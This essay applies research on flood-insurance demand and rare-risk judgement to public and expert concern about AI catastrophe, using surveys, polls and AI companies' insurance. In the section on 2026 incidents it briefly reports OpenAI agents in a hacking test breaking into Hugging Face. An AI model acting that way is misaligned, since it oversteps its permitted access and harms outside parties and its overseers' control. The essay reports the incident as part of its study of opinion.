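Difficulty in valuing a 1% risk could push the two groups of bidders in opposite directions. One person might offer a dollar to be safe, while another might simplify the problem by deciding that the red chip won't come out. But the arithmetic in McClelland's auctions was easy, and participants had 50 rounds to practise it. Any confusion was probably less about the expected loss than about how much more than 40 cents to pay to avoid the risk.

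## What makes people start or stop insuring against a rare loss?

People tend to keep buying insurance or keep going without it, but a disaster can change that for a while. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, counted federal flood policies in 2,704 American counties and found that purchases jumped after a flood, but the increase faded within a decade.

### After a flood

Gallagher studied floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration, comparing the communities they damaged with others in the same state and year. The number of flood insurance policies per person rose 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the year after, at 9% above its earlier level. It then declined steadily, and after nine years he could no longer detect a difference. Prices can't explain the jump, because the federal program charged almost the same premiums before and after a flood.

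In a town where 100 of 1,000 homes have flood insurance, a 9% rise would add only nine policies and leave 891 homes uninsured. Many of those homes may stand on high ground, but a flood in their own town evidently does not persuade most uninsured people to buy insurance. Gallagher couldn't follow individual policies, so some of the rise may come from owners keeping policies they would otherwise have cancelled.

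The size of the jump is puzzling for a different reason. Most towns have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little information. In Gallagher's basic model, a resident's estimate of the yearly chance of a flood is

(S + α) / (t + α + β),

where S is the number of floods in the past t years, and α and β represent what she believed at the start. Suppose that her county has had eight major floods in 50 years, evenly spread, and that she goes only by this record. Her estimate is 16%, and another flood next year raises it to 9/51, or about 18%. But if she counts each year 10% less than the year after it, her estimate jumps to about 24%, then drops quickly as the flood recedes into the past. When Gallagher simulated both kinds of learning, the version that gave every year equal weight produced too small a jump and too slow a decline. The versions that discounted older floods fitted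 the data much better.

Insurance purchases may fall back after a flood because newcomers replace residents who experienced it, rather than because residents forget. On average, newcomers replace about 5.5% of a county's people each year, and a model in which people consider only the floods since they arrived could also match the data. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, as this explanation predicts. But if short memories came mainly from people moving, counties with many newcomers should also have had a larger jump in purchases after a flood, and they did not.

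Television coverage also matters. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area, policies rose by about 3%, a third of the rise in flooded communities. People far from a flood responded as much as those nearby, even though some of these markets are very large (the one around Minneapolis stretches more than 400 miles). They responded no more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history like their own. In flooded communities, less costly floods raised purchases as much as costlier ones. People therefore seem to react more to being reminded of floods than to what a particular flood reveals about their own risk.

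Some people start or stop buying insurance for reasons unrelated to their view of the danger. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* reports that take-up rose and fell with American house prices. An owner who owes the bank nearly as much as her house is worth has less of her own money to protect, so she may drop her policy even if her view of the flood risk hasn't changed.

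### Learning from years without a disaster

Most people who judge a rare risk by their own experience will think it smaller than it is. If the chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each year, about 90% of homeowners will see no flood in ten years. Going only by what they have seen, they would put the annual chance at zero. The other 10% will see at least one flood and would put it at 1 in 10 or more. The average of all these estimates is the correct 1 in 100.

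Experience alone could therefore produce a large group who ignore the risk and a small group who exaggerate it, even if everyone reasons the same way. But it would create bigger differences between towns than between neighbours, because people on the same street usually see the same floods. It also can't explain why bids split in McClelland's auctions, where participants knew the odds.

People react to experience even when they know the odds. Shafran (2011), in *Self-protection against repeated low probability risks*, gave 58 students $30 each and told them their exact chance of a loss. They could pay 2 or 3 cents a round to halve that chance. Halving it saved them 3 cents a round on average, whether the loss was rare and large or common and small. The students decided first for a single round, then once for 100 rounds together, and then separately in each of 100 rounds, seeing the result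 every time.

| Chance and size of loss | Price of halving the chance | Protected for one round | Protected for 100 rounds, deciding once | Protected when deciding every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of losing $3 | 2 cents | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| 2% chance of losing $3 | 3 cents | 36% | 36% | 14% |
| 40% chance of losing 15 cents | 2 cents | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| 40% chance of losing 15 cents | 3 cents | 58% | 67% | 52% |

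Use of protection fell most sharply among students who faced the rare loss at the higher price. They chose it only 14% of the time when they decided round by round, though that group had just 11 members. Experience did not always discourage people from choosing protection, since its use did not decline among those who paid 2 cents.

Students facing the rare loss had little to learn from, since fewer than 2% of their rounds ended in one. Those who were protected kept paying and usually saw no benefit. A loss made students more likely to change their choice. Unprotected students often began to pay for protection, and protected students often stopped. In the model that best fitted the rare-loss group, each round counted only about half as much as the one after it, so a loss five rounds earlier had almost no influence.

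Protection in this experiment differed from insurance because a student could pay for it and still lose the $3, so a cautious person might reasonably refuse it. The experience also doesn't seem to have changed the students' considered views. When Shafran again asked the low-price groups to make one decision for 100 rounds, 31 of the 35 students chose as they had before.

In *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard*, Royal (2017) tested when 156 students would buy insurance without knowing their exact risk. Each owned an imaginary property worth $30, with either a 5% or a 15% yearly chance of a disaster that would destroy half or all of its value. In one part, the students saw the 19-year histories of eight properties and decided whether to insure each for one year. In another, they went through 19 simulated years with a single property before they could buy insurance, then chose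 each year whether to buy it.

Royal found that students insured 8 to 10 percentage points less often in the repeated task, after controlling for the disasters they had seen. They did not give recent disasters more weight than older ones, which conflicts with Shafran's result. Disasters that affected their own earnings influenced their choices three to four times as much as those they only read about. This is close to the ratio between flooded and dry communities in Gallagher's data.

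In Royal's experiment, it was partly reasonable for students to buy less insurance after quiet years. When people don't know the odds, a quiet history is evidence that the risk is low. A student who reasoned perfectly would start with an estimate of 10%, halfway between the two possible risks, and lower it to about 6% after 19 years without a disaster. But a quiet history becomes misleading when people rely on ten quiet years and ignore a century of records.

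Students also tended to repeat their previous choice, whatever had happened since. When a disaster is rare, this habit tends to keep people uninsured if they start that way, because they will probably go a long time before anything prompts them to reconsider.

### From one year to thirty

A 1% yearly chance of a flood amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, since 1 − 0.99^30 is about 0.26. Someone who ignores risks below a certain threshold might dismiss the 1% figure but take the 26% figure seriously.

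The idea that people take more precautions when they see a risk added up over many years goes back to research on seat belts. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) estimated that 1 in 3.5 million car trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance rose to roughly 1% for death and 33% for injury. They gave 79 people either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more, while 10% of the other group expected to change their behaviour. But the researchers also told one group that seat belts were important and the other that they were unnecessary, so the figures may not explain the whole difference.

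*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six online experiments that better isolated the effect of the numbers. In the first, 1,076 people started each round with $95 and chose between paying 45 cents and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Some learned only the 1% figure, and others learned that the chance of at least one loss in 30 plays was 26%. The researchers paid a few randomly chosen participants according to their choices.

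The 26% figure raised the share who paid in the first round by 12 percentage points. When the researchers described the same choice as flood insurance, the increase was 15 points, from about 62%. Among people in flood-prone American counties, the increase was only 6 points, but 72% of them bought insurance even with the yearly figure. The effect generally did not shrink over 15 rounds, although in the flood-prone sample it disappeared in the round after a flood.

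Confusion may explain part of the effect. Each premium covered one year, in which the chance of a loss was 1%. Anyone who compared that premium with the 30-year figure of 26% would have thought the policy worth 26 times its price. People in the flood-prone counties who saw both figures bought insurance less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure and more often than those who saw only the yearly one. These differences were only 2 to 3 points, and they became clear only when the researchers combined all 15 rounds.

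People took some account of the period, but not enough. In another experiment, raising the stated chance from 1% to 63% increased purchases by 21 percentage points when the period was 200 years, and by about twice as much when it was 10 years. A 63% chance over 10 years implies a yearly risk almost 20 times as high as the same chance over 200 years.

### Off zero, or higher bids for everyone?

These experiments recorded only whether people bought at a stated price, so they can't directly show what happened to the zero bidders, but one result gives a hint. When the researchers raised the premium from the fair price to nearly three times that, fewer people bought, but the 30-year figure increased purchases about as much as before. If the figure had only raised bids from slightly below the fair price to slightly above it, it would have made no difference at the higher price. Either some people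 raised their bids a lot, perhaps from zero, or the figure raised bids across a wide range.

Bradt separated these effects by asking 320 people what they would pay each month to insure an imaginary $300,000 house. The house had a 1% yearly chance of $75,000 in flood damage, which made the fair premium $62.50 a month.

| How he described the risk | Share willing to pay | Average bid among those willing | Average bid overall |
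|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 89% | $65 | $58 |
| 1 in 100, after a short lesson on frequencies | 81% | $61 | $50 |
| 1% a year and 26% over 30 years | 89% | $69 | $61 |
| The same, after pictures and facts about coastal floods | 99% | $73 | $71 |

The 30-year figure alone did not increase the share of people willing to pay and had no statistically clear effect on bids. Adding the pictures and facts increased both that share and the bids of those willing to pay. The overall average rose by $13, with about $6 coming from the larger share and about $7 from the higher bids. Bradt's main analysis found the total effect statistically significant, but a simpler comparison of the averages did not. The lesson on frequencies reduced bids, possibly because it made people more aware of how small the risk was.

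His method could hardly have revealed two extreme groups. Respondents chose their bids on a slider from $0 to $125, which capped bids at twice the expected loss and put the fair premium exactly in the middle. The choices were also hypothetical, and he counted people who answered "maybe" as willing to consider insurance. The results suggest that vivid descriptions can reduce the number of zero bids, but they also raise the bids of people who were already willing to pay, which makes the problem worse for anyone inclined to overpay.

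### Bundles, defaults and longer contracts

Insurers can also bundle several risks into one policy. This could lift the combined probability above a person's threshold, but experiments on bundling have given conflicting results. Most American companies had terrorism insurance while it came with their property insurance, but few bought it when insurers first sold it separately. Its price had also risen sharply, so this is a rough real-world test of bundling.

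A policy that bundles several risks may sell badly if its description is too general. People found flight insurance covering any cause less appealing than insurance covering terrorism alone, so an insurer that adds flood cover to a home policy might do better to mention floods by name than to promise cover against everything. Including floods would at least protect the many homeowners who wrongly believe their policy already covers flood damage.

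Under automatic enrolment, people stay insured unless they opt out, so inertia favours insurance. The best-known evidence comes from car insurance. New Jersey drivers received a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue unless they asked for the full right, and only about 20% asked. Pennsylvania drivers had the full right unless they gave it up, and about 75% kept it. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues described this contrast in the 1993 paper that also includes their terrorism comparison. Homeowners might be quicker to opt out of a flood policy that adds hundreds of dollars to their bills, but many would probably keep it.

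Flood policies last one year, and owners lose their cover if they don't renew. Florida had about 985,000 federal flood policies in 2000, and only about 370,000 of them were still in force five years later, according to research by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Carolyn Kousky, though some of the owners had presumably moved. Gallagher suggests multi-year contracts or automatic renewal to keep people insured after the memory of a flood fades.

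He also sees a danger in this. By the program's estimates, most homeowners pay 30% to 40% more than their expected loss, and people who buy because a recent flood alarmed them may buy too much. At that markup the Dutch homeowner should buy little or no cover, so a long contract could lock her into a bad deal. Wagner found much lower prices relative to payouts in high-risk coastal zones, where a long contract would be a better deal. Neither the decline after floods nor the Florida figures show how many people would agree to such a contract.

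### Should insurance be compulsory?

In 1972 the head of the federal flood program, George Bernstein, told a Senate subcommittee that "people do not buy insurance voluntarily unless there is pressure on them". Slovic and colleagues, who quote him, add that even 90% premium subsidies had not stimulated sales. Purchases grew quickly after Congress required flood insurance for many mortgages in 1973. But Gallagher calculates from government figures that 97% of policyholders bought by choice, which would mean the requirement accounts for few of the policies in his data.

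Shafran proposes frequent inspections with small fines for people who fail to protect themselves. The fines turn a rare, large loss into a common, small one, which his students were much more willing to avoid. People may also accept compulsory protection more readily when they think about the risk over a lifetime. In the seat-belt study, 78% of those who saw the lifetime figures favoured compulsory protection, compared with 54% of those who saw the single-trip figures.

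The main objection to a mandate is that it forces people to pay for something they don't value. In the imaginary Village A, the fair premium for flood insurance is 60 euros a year. Six of ten homeowners bid nothing for it, and the other four bid at least 100 euros. The four would buy it anyway, so a mandate at 60 euros affects only the six. Together they would pay 360 euros a year for insurance that, judging by their bids, is worth nothing to them.

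Schwarcz argues that most such refusals are probably mistakes, because people misjudge rare risks or never consider insurance at all. But he thinks some choices that look irrational may be informed, so he prefers measures that leave people free to choose. If all six homeowners are mistaken and the policy is worth 69 euros to each of them, the mandate benefits them by 54 euros in total. With a 20% loading, full cover costs 72 euros, and the mandate harms them slightly even though they were wrong about the risk. For a risk of 1 in 100, however, each would gain about 89 euros a year at the fair price. The case for compulsion is therefore much stronger where floods are fairly likely and premiums are close to the expected loss.

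When disaster aid covers part of the damage, taxpayers bear some of the cost of a homeowner's decision not to buy insurance. Chaudhry and colleagues report that the federal government paid more than $1.2 billion in housing assistance after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and that officials estimated only 17% of the worst-affected residents had flood insurance. Requiring homeowners to buy flood insurance would not save all of this money, because the insurance does not cover temporary housing.

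The prospect of aid also leads some people to refuse insurance by mistake. *Flood risk and the U.S. housing market* suggests that many households may wrongly expect the government to give them enough help after a flood. Homeowners who rely on aid that won't come, or who think their home policy covers floods, are refusing because of a false belief, not because they have decided that insurance is worthless. Overriding their refusals is easier to defend than overriding informed ones, though correcting their beliefs might be enough.

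A mandate would also bring in people whose houses are safer than their premiums imply. Bradt and colleagues found strong evidence that when buying is voluntary, the program attracts customers who are more likely to claim, because it doesn't use all the available information about risk. Requiring everyone to buy would lower the average customer's risk, but the owners of safer houses would then subsidize the rest.

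Automatic enrolment avoids some of this, because anyone who doesn't value the policy can leave. But it works largely because people don't get around to leaving, so some of those who stay will pay for insurance they would never have chosen.

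## What do these models predict about concern over AI catastrophe?

Nobody sells insurance against AI destroying humanity, so researchers can't use bids or sales figures to measure how much people value protection from it. Some have instead used experiments on insurance, electric shocks and polluted water to predict how people react to catastrophes they have never experienced. Some expect people to neglect these risks, while others expect them to overreact to any frightening, unlikely disaster.

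### The case for neglect and the case for overreaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction, and so neglect it, because nobody can recall an example. He cites 1962 research on flood plains, where people seemed to worry only about losses up to those caused by the largest recent flood. If people judge AI the same way, years of minor failures could persuade them that AI only fails in minor ways.

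Yudkowsky also argues that concern grows much more slowly than the number of lives at stake. In one study he describes, a 600-fold increase in the risk from chlorinated drinking water only quadrupled what people would pay to avoid it, from $3.78 to $15.23. He suspects that extinction triggers a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child wonder whether humanity deserves to survive.

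People may also fail to act on a danger they have noticed. In an experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, 75% of people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming from under a door, but only 10% did so when they were sitting with two actors who ignored it. People who behave like this are waiting to see whether anyone else is alarmed. They have not dismissed the risk as improbable, so telling them the probability may make little difference.

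The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener reaches a similar conclusion in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). He argues that people neglect rare catastrophes because they cannot recall any, because mass death numbs them, and because the threat of punishment does little to deter those who might cause one. He therefore expects experts to worry about these catastrophes more than the public does, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about risks people have experienced. But he warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

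Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) make the case for overreaction in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An official commission expected the accident to cause less than one case of cancer, yet the public reaction stopped the construction of new American nuclear plants for 30 years. Power companies built coal and oil plants instead, which surely did more harm to people's health. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided nuclear disaster, came out the same month as the accident and gave people something vivid to imagine.

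Zeckhauser and Sunstein also asked law students how much money they would demand to accept a painful electric shock after class. The median answer was $50 whether the shock was certain or had only a 1% chance of happening. In other research they cite, people found a risk from nuclear waste much more threatening than an identical risk from radon, a naturally occurring gas that seeps into basements. Outrage at having the risk imposed on them mattered almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the risk itself. AI could provoke similar outrage, since a few companies are developing it and most people have no say.

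Both arguments depend on people responding too little to the size of a risk, which can make them overreact to small risks and neglect large ones. The law students offered an average of $211 to remove a 1 in a million risk of cancer, which values a life at $211 million. The same offer to remove a 1 in 200 risk of death would value a life at only about $42,000. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that people who neglect probabilities will do too little about likely dangers. Whether people overreact to AI therefore depends on how dangerous it is.

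### What a split would look like

If people treat AI catastrophe as they treated rare losses in the bidding experiments, many will ignore it and a minority will give it a great deal of weight. Those who ignore it may not be a majority, since only a quarter of the Dutch homeowners in Robinson and Botzen's study bid nothing even at the lowest probability.

These models predict that people who take the risk seriously will respond weakly to its probability, as the students in Jena did. Someone who fears AI would be almost as willing to support a costly precaution when told the risk is 1% as when told it is 10%.

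Vague odds should reduce the number of people who dismiss the risk, as they reduced the number of zero bids in Schade and colleagues' experiment. Concern should also jump after an alarming incident and then fade, as demand for flood insurance does. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) made a similar prediction about climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*. She argues that unlikely events usually cause too little concern, but too much when they happen.

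### A century or a decade

Whether the risk of an AI catastrophe falls below someone's threshold of concern depends on the period she has in mind. A 5% chance over a century averages about 0.05% a year, or 1 in 1,950, while a 5% chance over a decade averages about 0.5% a year, or 1 in 195. Someone who ignores yearly risks below 1 in 500 would dismiss the first risk and take the second seriously.

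Experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, in the largest survey of the field. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years, and their median answer was 5%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, people with excellent forecasting records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists in AI risk gave 3%. In September 2026, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

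| Estimate | Chance over the whole period | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Specialists in the same tournament, by 2100 | 3% | About 1 in 2,600 |
| AI researchers, within 100 years | 5% | About 1 in 1,950 |
| Senior safety researcher, within ten years | Above 10% | Above 1 in 95 |

These yearly averages assume that the danger is spread evenly. If most of it falls in the few years after companies first build AI systems that outperform people at everything, the average is far too low for those years and too high for the rest. A 5% chance over a century could be a 5% chance over the next decade, followed by 90 safe years.

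People may also never convert the risk to a yearly figure. Someone who compares the full 5% with a threshold of 1 in 500 will take it seriously whatever period it covers. Chaudhry and colleagues found that people bought more flood insurance when they saw the risk added up over 30 years, and that they gave too little weight to the length of the period. Most polls about AI ask whether it will ever end humanity, with no time limit. If the threshold idea is right, fewer people should ignore the risk in those polls than in a poll about the next year.

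People have used a similar approach for other causes of extinction. Sandman (2016), a consultant on communicating risk, discusses a report that puts an average person's chance of dying in an extinction event at over five times the chance of dying in a car accident. The comparison makes a remote danger sound familiar, but it sets a guess about extinction against a count of car deaths.

The AI researchers' own answers changed little with the time period they were asked about. Those asked about extinction with no time limit also gave a median of 5%. They may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or given little thought to the time limit.

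The wording mattered more. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that humans would lose control of AI systems, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Expertise evidently doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, which travellers also made when they offered more for insurance against terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause.

The researchers' answers don't show a clear split. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. When the median was 5%, few can have answered between 5% and 10%, probably because people prefer round numbers. The averages were between 14% and 19%, well above the medians, so a minority must have given very high figures, but these look more like a long tail than a second peak.

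### How worried is the public?

Polls with several possible answers give a rough idea of how concern is distributed. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. In March 2026, it asked about technology in general (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers from September 2026 to a milder question, whether future AI could threaten human survival.

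| Poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not very concerned | Not at all concerned | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 11% |
| YouGov, March 2026 (any technology) | 14% | 26% | 26% | 19% | 15% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 38% | 35% | 14% | 11% | 2% |

If the public were divided like the homeowners of Village A, most people would choose one of the two extreme answers. In each YouGov poll, more people chose the two middle answers than the two extremes. In the Quinnipiac poll, equal shares chose the extremes and the middle, but only because so many people were very concerned. "Not at all concerned" was the least common of the four answers.

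These scales are too crude to rule out a split in what people would pay. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" might pay nothing or a large sum for a precaution. McClelland and colleagues found two peaks in the risk estimates of residents near the waste site in Monterey Park, but they used a much finer scale.

A poll for *Politico* asked more directly about likelihood. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% of Americans were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. A report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), divides the 22% into 15% who saw a small risk and 7% who saw none.

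If these figures are right, fewer people dismiss AI catastrophe completely than dismiss floods. In the survey of Dutch homeowners behind river dikes, 28% said a flood would never reach their home. We would expect this difference if vague odds make people less dismissive, though admitting that a risk exists is also easier than paying for protection against it.

If the 17% at the other extreme mean what they say, they believe the probability is high, like the Dutch homeowners who expected a flood every ten years. Their concern would then not come from dread or from giving a small probability too much weight, and we would need to know why their estimates are so much higher than those of most researchers.

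But people's stated probabilities may not mean much. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 Americans told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In a poll five months later, only 41% were at least somewhat concerned that any technology, which would include AI, would end the human race. More people seem to have thought the disaster likely than were worried about it. The polls used different samples, and some respondents may think AI could destroy humanity without killing everyone. Naming AI may also have made the danger easier to picture.

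People's estimates of the risk can depend heavily on how they are asked to state them. In a survey connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament, American graduates gave a median probability of a few per cent for extinction caused by AI. When the researchers asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to less than one in a million. Someone who could give either answer probably has no settled estimate to compare with a model's threshold.

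Wiener's prediction that experts will worry more than the public has mixed support. In late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. But people who call themselves knowledgeable are not always experts. In the March 2026 poll, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about technology ending humanity, almost the same as the 41% of all Americans. The public also seems to state higher probabilities than the researchers do, although asking in a different format could reverse this.

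Much of the public's concern about AI is not about extinction. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and young adults are increasingly worried about jobs. When YouGov asked about possible causes of extinction in April 2023, at least four other causes worried more people than AI did. Someone might believe an AI catastrophe is quite possible but rarely think about it.

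### Before and after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluator METR published an investigation in August. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to slow down together. The *Politico* poll ran from September 13 to 15, so it measured opinion while these events were in the news.

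None of the polls discussed here used the same question about extinction immediately before and after the Hugging Face attack. The closest comparison is in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

This doesn't fit well with the idea that a vivid incident alarms everyone who hears about it. Liberals and conservatives may have seen different coverage, or interpreted the same events through their views of government and business. Some of the gap existed before the attack. In the March poll about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In a later September poll, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big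 benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Other before-and-after comparisons suggest that the incidents changed broad attitudes only a little. In late September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as at the end of March. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast, and in September, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The questions differ, so the six-point gap may not reflect a real increase.

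Concern has risen and fallen before. The share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November and 36% at the end of 2024. The first poll came less than two weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, so the decline may reflect concern fading after that news. However, in April YouGov asked about extinction after two other questions, which may have made people more worried. Concern began to rise again in 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

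Incidents like this one could also make people less worried about extinction. Yudkowsky's flood-plain example implies that the worst event people remember can become the worst they expect. After an AI agent breaks into a website, people may come to fear hacking rather than the end of humanity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Most Americans do worry about agents acting on their own, though, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

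It is too early to know whether the concern of September 2026 will fade. Demand for flood insurance took about nine years to return to normal after a flood, but AI may not go nine years without another incident. Each new incident would remind people of the danger, so concern could stay steady because of frequent reminders rather than a lasting change in what people believe.

### Supporting precautions and paying for them

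People give up nothing by telling a pollster they are worried, so a better test of concern is to ask what they would give up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Support was lower for a more specific sacrifice. According to Sputnik, 43% of the *Politico* poll's respondents would let the United States fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. In the same poll, 48% favoured pausing development of more advanced systems.

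These questions resemble offers of insurance without a price. Most people would probably accept slower progress if they gave up nothing for it, but a person who supports a pause might change her mind if it raised her taxes by $500 or delayed a treatment she needs. None of these polls measured how much of their own money people would pay, so they can't show whether willingness to pay has two peaks.

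SmarterArticles describes it as puzzling that people can say AI may destroy humanity and then ask a chatbot to draft an email. This behaviour is easier to explain than a homeowner's decision to go without flood insurance. A homeowner who buys insurance gets all the benefit of her payment, but one person who stops using AI barely changes a risk that everyone shares.

Suppose the risk over the next decade is 5%, and it would fall to 4% if a billion people stopped using AI. Each person who stopped would reduce the risk by 1 in 100 billion. If she valued her own life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, that reduction would be worth a hundredth of a cent to her. If she valued the lives of all 8 billion people just as highly, it would be worth $800,000. So her choice would reveal more about her altruism, or about whether she thinks a boycott would work, than about how she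 judges the risk.

Voting for a tax that everyone would pay avoids part of this problem, because each person's payment would come with everyone else's. But people could still pay only to make the disaster less likely, as in Shafran's experiment, and not to insure against it, because money is no use to anyone after human extinction. Someone who votes against an AI safety tax may therefore doubt that it would reduce the risk.

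### Neglect or disagreement?

These models explain how people treat small probabilities, but many AI researchers don't think the probability of an AI catastrophe is small. Few of the Dutch homeowners refused to pay anything once the chance of a flood reached 1 in 100. If someone believes the chance of an AI catastrophe is over 10% in ten years and does nothing, a threshold of concern probably doesn't explain why. She may think nothing she does will help, or care little about what happens after her own lifetime.

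Someone who believes the risk is close to zero may have good reasons too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies. A reader convinced by this would be right to worry little, just as some Dutch homeowners were right that no flood could reach them.

Official estimates help show who is wrong about flood risk, but for AI the answer depends on whose estimate we use. If a life is worth $10 million, removing the whole risk for one year would be worth about $490 to each person by the skilled forecasters' estimate, $5,100 by the AI researchers' and more than $100,000 by the senior safety researcher's. Someone who offered $1,000 would be paying about twice what the protection was worth by the lowest estimate, but less than a hundredth of its worth by the highest. These sums count only the person's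 own life, and few people could afford the largest.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks well-qualified people have overlooked this in debates about AI. His rule conflicts with using the same threshold of concern however bad the outcome, but it is not an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Yudkowsky cautions readers of his list of biases that anyone can find a psychological error to explain an opponent's view, so the first task is to show that the opponent has the facts wrong.

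### Evidence that would count against the models

An experiment could test whether the insurance models apply to AI. Researchers would describe the risk differently to each of several randomly chosen groups, then ask people how much yearly tax they would accept to remove it. The table assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the period.

| What people are told | Someone who weighs probabilities correctly | Someone who ignores any stated risk below 1 in 500 | Someone who neglects probability |
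|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over a century | Pays a certain amount | Pays | Pays a lot |
| 0.05% a year | Pays the same amount | Pays nothing | Pays a lot |
| 5% over a decade | Pays about ten times as much | Pays | Pays a lot |
| 0.5% a year | Pays about ten times as much | Pays | Pays a lot |

If about as many people refused to pay when the risk was given as 0.05% a year as when it was given as 5% over a century, a threshold would not explain why they dismiss AI risk. They might instead distrust the figure or the government. If the average payment among those willing to pay rose roughly in proportion to the yearly risk, Sunstein's argument would not apply to them either. To distinguish people who place a low value on reducing the risk from those who place none on it, the researchers would also have to allow very small payments and ask those who refused to pay why they refused.

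A single peak in the distribution of payments would count against a split, even if the average payment were far from the expected loss. So would evidence that people who dismiss the risk and people who fear it mainly disagree about facts, such as whether companies can control their systems. The researchers could test for such disagreement by asking both groups to assume the same probability and the same effect of the tax. If their payments then became similar, the groups would differ in their beliefs rather than in how they treat small risks.

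To measure how incidents affect concern, pollsters would need to ask the same people the same question over several years. The comparison with flood insurance would fail if concern stayed high through a long period without new incidents or warnings. It would also fail if incidents raised concern only when they gave people new information about the risk, and not when they merely reminded people of a danger they already knew about.

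## Do AI companies underinsure against catastrophic losses?

AI companies seem to have very little insurance against the worst disasters their systems could cause short of human extinction, such as an AI agent shutting down a power grid. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that these companies give such risks too little attention, partly for the same psychological reasons that lead people to neglect the risk of floods. Even a company that judges the risk correctly may go without insurance, because bankruptcy would limit its losses or because nobody will sell it a policy at a reasonable price.

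### From homeowners to AI companies

Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI systems. He says AIUC did not fund the research and he finished it before he joined. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research. AIUC still stands to gain if policymakers come to see insurance as a way to make AI safer.

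He starts with individuals, repeating Kahneman and Tversky's point that people either ignore very small probabilities or greatly overweight them. He says that on the whole they buy too little insurance against rare disasters. Optimism makes this worse, because people can know the average risk and still believe their own is lower.

Trout extends the argument to companies, citing research that finds similar biases in managers. He says that managers who underestimate a disaster will also do too little to prevent it. Older companies in industries that have already had disasters tend to manage these risks better, so he expects young companies without that experience to do worst. Many AI companies are young, and their industry has never had a major accident. Founders of technology start-ups also tend to be optimistic and tolerant of risk. He adds that the company that builds the most powerful systems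 fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

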